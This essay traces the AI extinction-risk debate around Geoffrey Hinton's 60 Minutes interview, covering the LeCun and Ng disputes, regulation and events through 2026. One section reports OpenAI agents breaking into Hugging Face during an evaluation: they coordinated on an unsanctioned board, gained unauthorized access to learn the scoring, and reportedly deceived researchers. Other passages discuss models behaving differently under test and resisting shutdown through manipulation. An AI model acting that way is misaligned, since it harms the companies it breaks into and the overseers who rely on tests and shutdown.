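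The reply is weak because a technology's purpose does little to limit what people can do with it. LeCun made a better one in another post, arguing that AI that finds security holes will also help people close them. A nuclear bomb does not protect a city from another bomb in this way. But Hinton's joke was aimed at the assumption that the good side will always be stronger, which LeCun does make. When Perrigo asked about a person who deliberately gives an AI the goal of dominating, LeCun said, "it's my good AI against your bad AI", and compared the good ones to the police. Perrigo objected that the police have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that in the United States you can buy a gun anywhere.

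### Who gains from the fear

The dispute was also about money. Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore creating fear of human extinction. He said lobbyists were using this fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. Press reports soon said he had accused the companies of lying. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* puts the single word "lying" in quotation marks, but in the longer passages that Business Insider quotes, he speaks of "creating fear" and of a "bad idea".

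Ng gave his reasons in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a Halloween letter to readers of his newsletter, The Batch. He had sought out people who worried about extinction and asked them how it could happen. Some feared that a malicious person would use AI to make a bioweapon, and others that an AI system would inadvertently wipe out humanity, as humans have done to other species. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague" and said he couldn't disprove them, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens here to destroy everyone. He also reported that some high school students were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might lead to extinction.

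Ng was right to want a more specific account of how extinction would happen. The alien comparison is less fair, because companies were spending billions of dollars to make AI more capable, and there is no similar effort to create aliens. The students were taking courses designed by a company backed by AI Fund, which Ng founded. His letter lists the incentives that researchers, charities and politicians have to spread fear, but it doesn't mention that AI investors have incentives to calm that fear.

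Hinton replied on October 31 that his departure from Google did not fit the claim that the extinction warning was a conspiracy of big technology companies. "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat," he wrote in a post that SiliconANGLE (2023) carried the same day. This is a good answer to a charge of bad faith, at least in his own case. However, Ng had not named Hinton, and Ng's letter granted that many worried people were sincere.

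LeCun's version of the charge is harder for Hinton to rebut because it doesn't depend on Hinton's motives. In a post quoted in Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), LeCun told him that "You and Yoshua [Bengio] are inadvertently helping" those who want to lock up AI research and ban open models. LeCun accused only the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of regulatory capture. In a long post quoted in Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*, he wrote that all three were doing "massive corporate lobbying".

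He posted that at least one big technology company, meaning Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk", which seemed to imply that others were. He then added that lying was "a big word that I haven't used" and that some technology leaders were genuinely worried, though wrong.

Regulatory capture is a real danger, but a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. Hinton's own proposals also don't seem to favor the industry. VentureBeat reports that a week earlier he, Bengio and 22 other experts had called on companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, which would cost the largest companies the most. Arguing against Ng, Elon Musk wrote that the risk lay in supercomputer clusters costing billions, "not some startup in a garage". Governments could write rules that apply only to such clusters. LeCun objected that fixed limits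 go out of date. In 2000 the PlayStation 2 games console exceeded an American export limit on computing power. A government can raise a limit, though it may be slow to do so.

LeCun had an interest too, since Meta gave its models away and rules against open models would have hurt the company. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 17 experts, defines "regulatory capture" as any case in which industry influence leads to policy that harms the public interest. That definition also covers a company talking a government out of a useful rule.

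Critics continued to accuse AI companies of stoking fear to win regulation that would favor them. In late 2025 LeCun accused Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten politicians, after the company reported that AI had carried out a cyberattack with almost no human oversight, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026) summarizes an interview in which Ng was still making the same case in August 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the companies with the most money and computing power were lobbying hardest for regulation, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could handle a complex certification process far more easily than startups. This supports the critics' prediction about who would benefit from regulation, but it doesn't show that the companies invented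 the danger.

Hinton and LeCun stayed on good terms. LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio, captioned "people can disagree about important things but still be good friends". Its place in the archive suggests that he posted it some days before the worst of the quarrel. The post drew about 9,000 likes, compared with 3,400 for his prediction that open-source models would soon be unbeatable.

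### Present harms

Other critics objected that warnings about extinction distract from the damage AI is already doing. Margaret Mitchell criticized Hinton for this in May 2023, just after he left Google. In *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, O'Brien (2023) quotes her as saying that he was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off". She was also upset that he had not spoken out while he had influence at Google, especially after the company forced out Gebru in 2020. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, in which Hinton had invested, told O'Brien that talk of models launching nuclear weapons was harmful to "real pragmatic policy efforts".

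Sarah Myers West, managing director of the nonprofit AI Now Institute, is sometimes counted with this group. Her best-known remark, from July 2023, is that "a lot of this is more rhetoric than grounded analysis". She was complaining about a lack of evidence, and the passage in AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) does not mention distraction. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, joined the quarrel on X and called the extinction claims a "quasi-religious ideology". Business Insider listed her among those who think such claims distract from copyright theft and job losses.

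Mitchell, Gomez and Myers West all spoke before the broadcast, and their objection applies to it only in part. Hinton put job losses first among the risks. But the CBS News transcript covers the other immediate risks, such as fake news and biased hiring, in a single sentence of narration, without an example or anyone harmed by them. A viewer would have learned much more about how machines might manipulate people in future than about how they already affect job applicants.

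Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones.

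This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about bias. It bears less on Gomez's worry. A survey respondent can be very concerned about two things at once, but a legislative committee that spends a week on extinction has one week less for everything else. A few headlines also don't have the same effect as months of coverage. To test the stronger form of the objection, researchers would have to measure what legislators, journalists and funders dropped when they took up existential risk.

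### LeCun in 2026 and the break-in at Hugging Face

LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, a company that builds systems meant to learn how the physical world works. Its approach reflects an argument he was already making in 2023, that language models will not reach human-level intelligence just by getting bigger.

The dominance argument had a rough practical test in July 2026, when OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored.

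Nobody had given these agents a drive to dominate, and they don't appear to have had one. They took access that nobody had granted them because it looked useful for a test, which is how such behaviour would arise according to the subgoal argument. So LeCun may be right that intelligence brings no desire to dominate, but that may give little protection.

The incident is much weaker evidence for a takeover. Getting into a company's computers to learn about a scoring system is far less than taking over, and about 500 of the agents did not join in. The evaluation was also about hacking, so the agents' misbehaviour was closer to their assigned task than it would have been for an agent doing someone's accounts.

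LeCun had also never vouched for these systems. In autumn 2023 he posted that AI built on the same design as the language models of the time would "still be difficult to control", and his assurances were about a different design that engineers had yet to invent. That makes his position more consistent, but it offers little reassurance while the leading companies keep building agents from language models.

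## How the interview was reused in debates on AI risk and regulation, 2023 to 2026

CBS reran the interview on June 16, 2024. The CBS episode guide lists it second that evening, between a report on a women's federal prison and an interview with the musician and actor Steven Van Zandt. The TV Ratings Guide's *Sunday TV Ratings 6/16/24* (2024) gives the episode 4.16 million viewers, less than half the October audience but more than any other broadcast network programme drew that night.

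60 Minutes fills its summer with repeats, so repeating the interview does not mean that CBS thought it especially important. All three segments that evening had aired before, and three weeks later the programme also repeated the report on 3D-printed houses from the October 8 edition.

CBS made few changes when it rebroadcast the interview in 2024. It added "As we first reported last year" to the October 2023 introduction, but the same sentence still promised a warning "tonight". Pelley still called Google's chatbot Bard, although Google had renamed it Gemini in February 2024. Hinton still said that AI might reason better than people "in five years' time", which anyone who missed the opening would have taken to mean 2029 instead of 2028. Pelley also still said that now was the moment for governments to regulate, without mentioning that the United States and the European Union had both adopted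 rules since October 2023.

CBS did not add a second expert to the Hinton segment either, although Marcus had complained about the lack of one and 60 Minutes had interviewed Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the future of AI seven weeks earlier.

Online, CBS News reused the title and summary of the 2023 clip, including the condition about responsible development that Hinton had not stated. CBS later released the interview again in its 60 Minutes Archive series. The summary of that undated release, *Geoffrey Hinton*, omits both the takeover and the condition. It says that Hinton warned in 2023 that "there was no guaranteed path to safety", which is close to what he told Pelley.

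### The executive order and California's SB 1047

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, 22 days after the original broadcast and just after U of T News had put Hinton's "turning point" remark in a headline. The White House had said in July that it was preparing an order, so the interview did not start that work. Among other things, the order required companies developing the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

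The next major dispute over regulation was about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. Hinton, Bengio and two other professors backed the bill in an open letter that August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

A letter about the bill was more useful to the bill's supporters than a television interview that did not name any bill. It is unclear how often lawmakers and campaigners on either side quoted the interview.

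Hinton's remark in the interview that he saw no path that guarantees safety supports a law like SB 1047, but an opponent could have quoted his statement "I'm not saying it will happen" or pointed out that he gave no probability. His answer about the off switch is also a problem for the bill's supporters, because the bill required developers to have one, and a switch protects people only from AI systems that can't talk them out of using it. Hinton supported the bill anyway, which makes sense if he thought that the models of the next few years would not be that persuasive.

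### After the Nobel Prize

Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics on October 8, 2024, a year to the day after the broadcast. Two days later, Fortune (2024) published a profile that called him the "front man of alarm" and quoted the 60 Minutes interview twice. It first quoted his remark that he could not see a path that guarantees safety. It then quoted his answer that AI will be able to manipulate people because it will have learned from novels and Machiavelli, and used this to support the fear that people will lose control of AI.

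The magazine's profile relied on old interviews, including ones with NPR and the New York Times, probably because Hinton had not responded to its request for comment. The profile also went a little beyond what he had told Pelley. It described AI systems that rewrite their own learning methods "and hide from humans", but on 60 Minutes he had spoken only of systems modifying themselves.

Fortune compared Hinton to Robert Oppenheimer, as Pelley had when he told viewers that Oppenheimer campaigned against the hydrogen bomb after inventing the atomic bomb. Unlike CBS, Fortune also told readers that Hinton's belief that AI understands what it says is controversial, and summarized the more common view.

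The Nobel Prize changed how journalists introduced Hinton. In 2023 Pelley cited his Turing Award, calling it the "Nobel Prize of computing". A 2025 CBS News interview opens with Hinton being woken in the middle of the night by news of his Nobel, and does not mention 60 Minutes. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) introduces him as a "computer scientist and Nobel laureate" before giving his estimate of the danger. "Godfather of AI" remained in use, usually in the same sentence as the Nobel.

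The Nobel committee honoured Hinton for work on neural networks, so the prize is good evidence that he understands how they learn. It is much weaker evidence that he can predict their effects on society, and his forecast about radiologists shows that he can get such predictions badly wrong. Hinton and LeCun both have a Turing Award, but only Hinton has a Nobel. To a reader who knows only their awards, the two men now look less evenly matched than in 2023, though the prize did not affect the arguments on either side.

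By 2025, articles about Hinton also usually gave his numerical estimate of the risk from AI, which he had not offered on 60 Minutes. CBS News reported that he saw a 10 to 20 percent risk that AI will eventually take control from humans. Snoswell and colleagues give the same range for human extinction within three decades. Both figures can be right only if nearly every AI takeover would lead to human extinction within that time.

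### What Hinton asked for in September 2026

By this time Hinton was campaigning regularly, often with Senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders interviewed him at Georgetown University in November 2025. According to the student newspaper The Hoya, both argued that AI could hit working-class people especially hard by replacing jobs.

Ten months later, Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI (Curi, 2026). It took place on September 16, 2026. Stan (2026) lists three speakers: Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face that July. The choice of Cotra suggests that the break-in was a main reason for the briefing. The 60 Minutes interview was almost three years old and had little to do with the briefing.

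None of the three was a sceptic. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Cotra had written in 2022 that unchecked AI development would probably end in a "full-blown AI takeover".

Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). This was a deadline for Congress to act, not a prediction of when AI might take over. He had given Pelley no deadline in the interview. Senators had reason not to take the year too literally, given his record with dates, but he could now point to real incidents of agents escaping their makers' restrictions, which he could not do in 2023.

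On 60 Minutes, Hinton made three requests but did not specify what kind of regulation he wanted. He was more specific in 2025, when he told CBS News that companies should use about a third of their computing power for safety research. CBS asked the companies how much they were using, and none gave a number.

In September 2026 Hinton wanted the government to have independent evaluators test AI models. Several leading companies had backed Anthropic's call to slow the development of the most advanced models, but he thought this was only better than nothing. He told the Atlantic that senators had responded well to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell.

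The case for independent testing follows naturally from what Hinton said in 2023. If engineers cannot look inside a neural network and tell what it will do, they have to test it, and a company that wants to sell the network is a poor choice of tester.

The comparison with medicines has a weak point, because an AI agent, unlike a pill, might behave differently when it is being tested. Hinton said that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had conspired to deceive researchers and hide what they did. An evaluator could therefore approve a model that behaves well only during testing. Evaluators would need access to records of what the agents did and wrote to each other, as METR had when it investigated the break-in, as well as to the finished product.

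Hinton also said that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. A week after the briefing, Sanders proposed a bill much closer to brakes. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Hinton's position was between the two, since in October 2025 he had signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. His views are consistent if the steering comparison applies only to AI short of superintelligence.

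### Two questions Pelley had asked

Pelley had asked why people could not just turn off a malevolent system, and Hinton had answered that it would manipulate them. The question arose again in the week of the Senate briefing, when a Republican senator tried to fast-track a bill that would let the government shut down any AI system that looked dangerous, but a fellow Republican's objection stopped it. Hinton told CNN that a kill switch would not hold up in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). "In the long run" qualifies his 2023 answer by leaving room for a kill switch that works for now.

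Pelley had also asked why AI systems would want to take over, a question Hinton left open in the broadcast. He answered it with an example in his interview with the Atlantic, which Ma summarizes. If somebody tells an AI system to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, he said, a moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realize that people want less carbon dioxide so they can live in a better world, and that getting rid of them is probably not what they meant.

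On its own, the example suggests that more intelligence makes AI safer. Hinton thought this might be true of a system whose main concern was human well-being, but said the main concern of today's systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". A system can understand what people meant and still not act on it. He added that even a benevolent system much smarter than people would often take control from them, "because that's the way to get stuff done".

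This argument from subgoals is a much better answer than the one CBS broadcast, but it still doesn't show how likely such behaviour is.

The day after the briefing, Constantin (2026) reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng also considered the warnings a wave of public relations meant to shape regulation, and that he had told a Senate forum the same thing in 2023.

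Congress was slow to act. On September 29, Speaker Mike Johnson appeared with President Trump and the heads of several AI companies after a White House meeting. Johnson promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

### CBS asks a sceptic

CBS returned to the subject on September 27, 2026, in a *Sunday Morning* report called *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, a blunter question than any Pelley asked Hinton. Correspondent David Pogue interviewed Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner about AI that teaches itself to become smarter and about AI agents going rogue. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of rapid AI progress, and Turner has published mathematical work on when AI systems tend to seek power. According to CBS News' *AI risks*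 (2026), Pogue also asked Ng whether people should take the recent warnings seriously.

This partly answers Marcus's complaint about 60 Minutes, because a sceptic could speak for himself. With the other two guests there, the warning also no longer depended on one man's reputation.

The selection of guests was still narrow, with three of the four there to talk about the dangers and the fourth to say whether people should believe them. Marcus's worry about unreliable machines and Margaret Mitchell's about present harms do not fit easily into a report about whether AI will kill everyone.

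CBS had also published a piece devoted to a sceptic that month, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings* (2026), in which Huang called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific. His company sells the chips that AI runs on, so he had at least as much at stake as the companies that critics accuse of spreading fear for profit.

### Public concern in 2026

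The day before the Senate briefing that September, Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the previous week. Answers to a survey taken that autumn would have reflected this surge, the Hugging Face break-in and what people had learned from three years of using chatbots, so they would be even weaker evidence of the interview's effect than a poll from late 2023.

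CBS interviewed Hinton about the dangers of AI in March 2023, October 2023, 2025 and September 2026, and showed the October interview twice. By then, asking people whether they remembered the October 2023 interview would not help much, because someone who remembered seeing him on CBS could have been thinking of any of these broadcasts.
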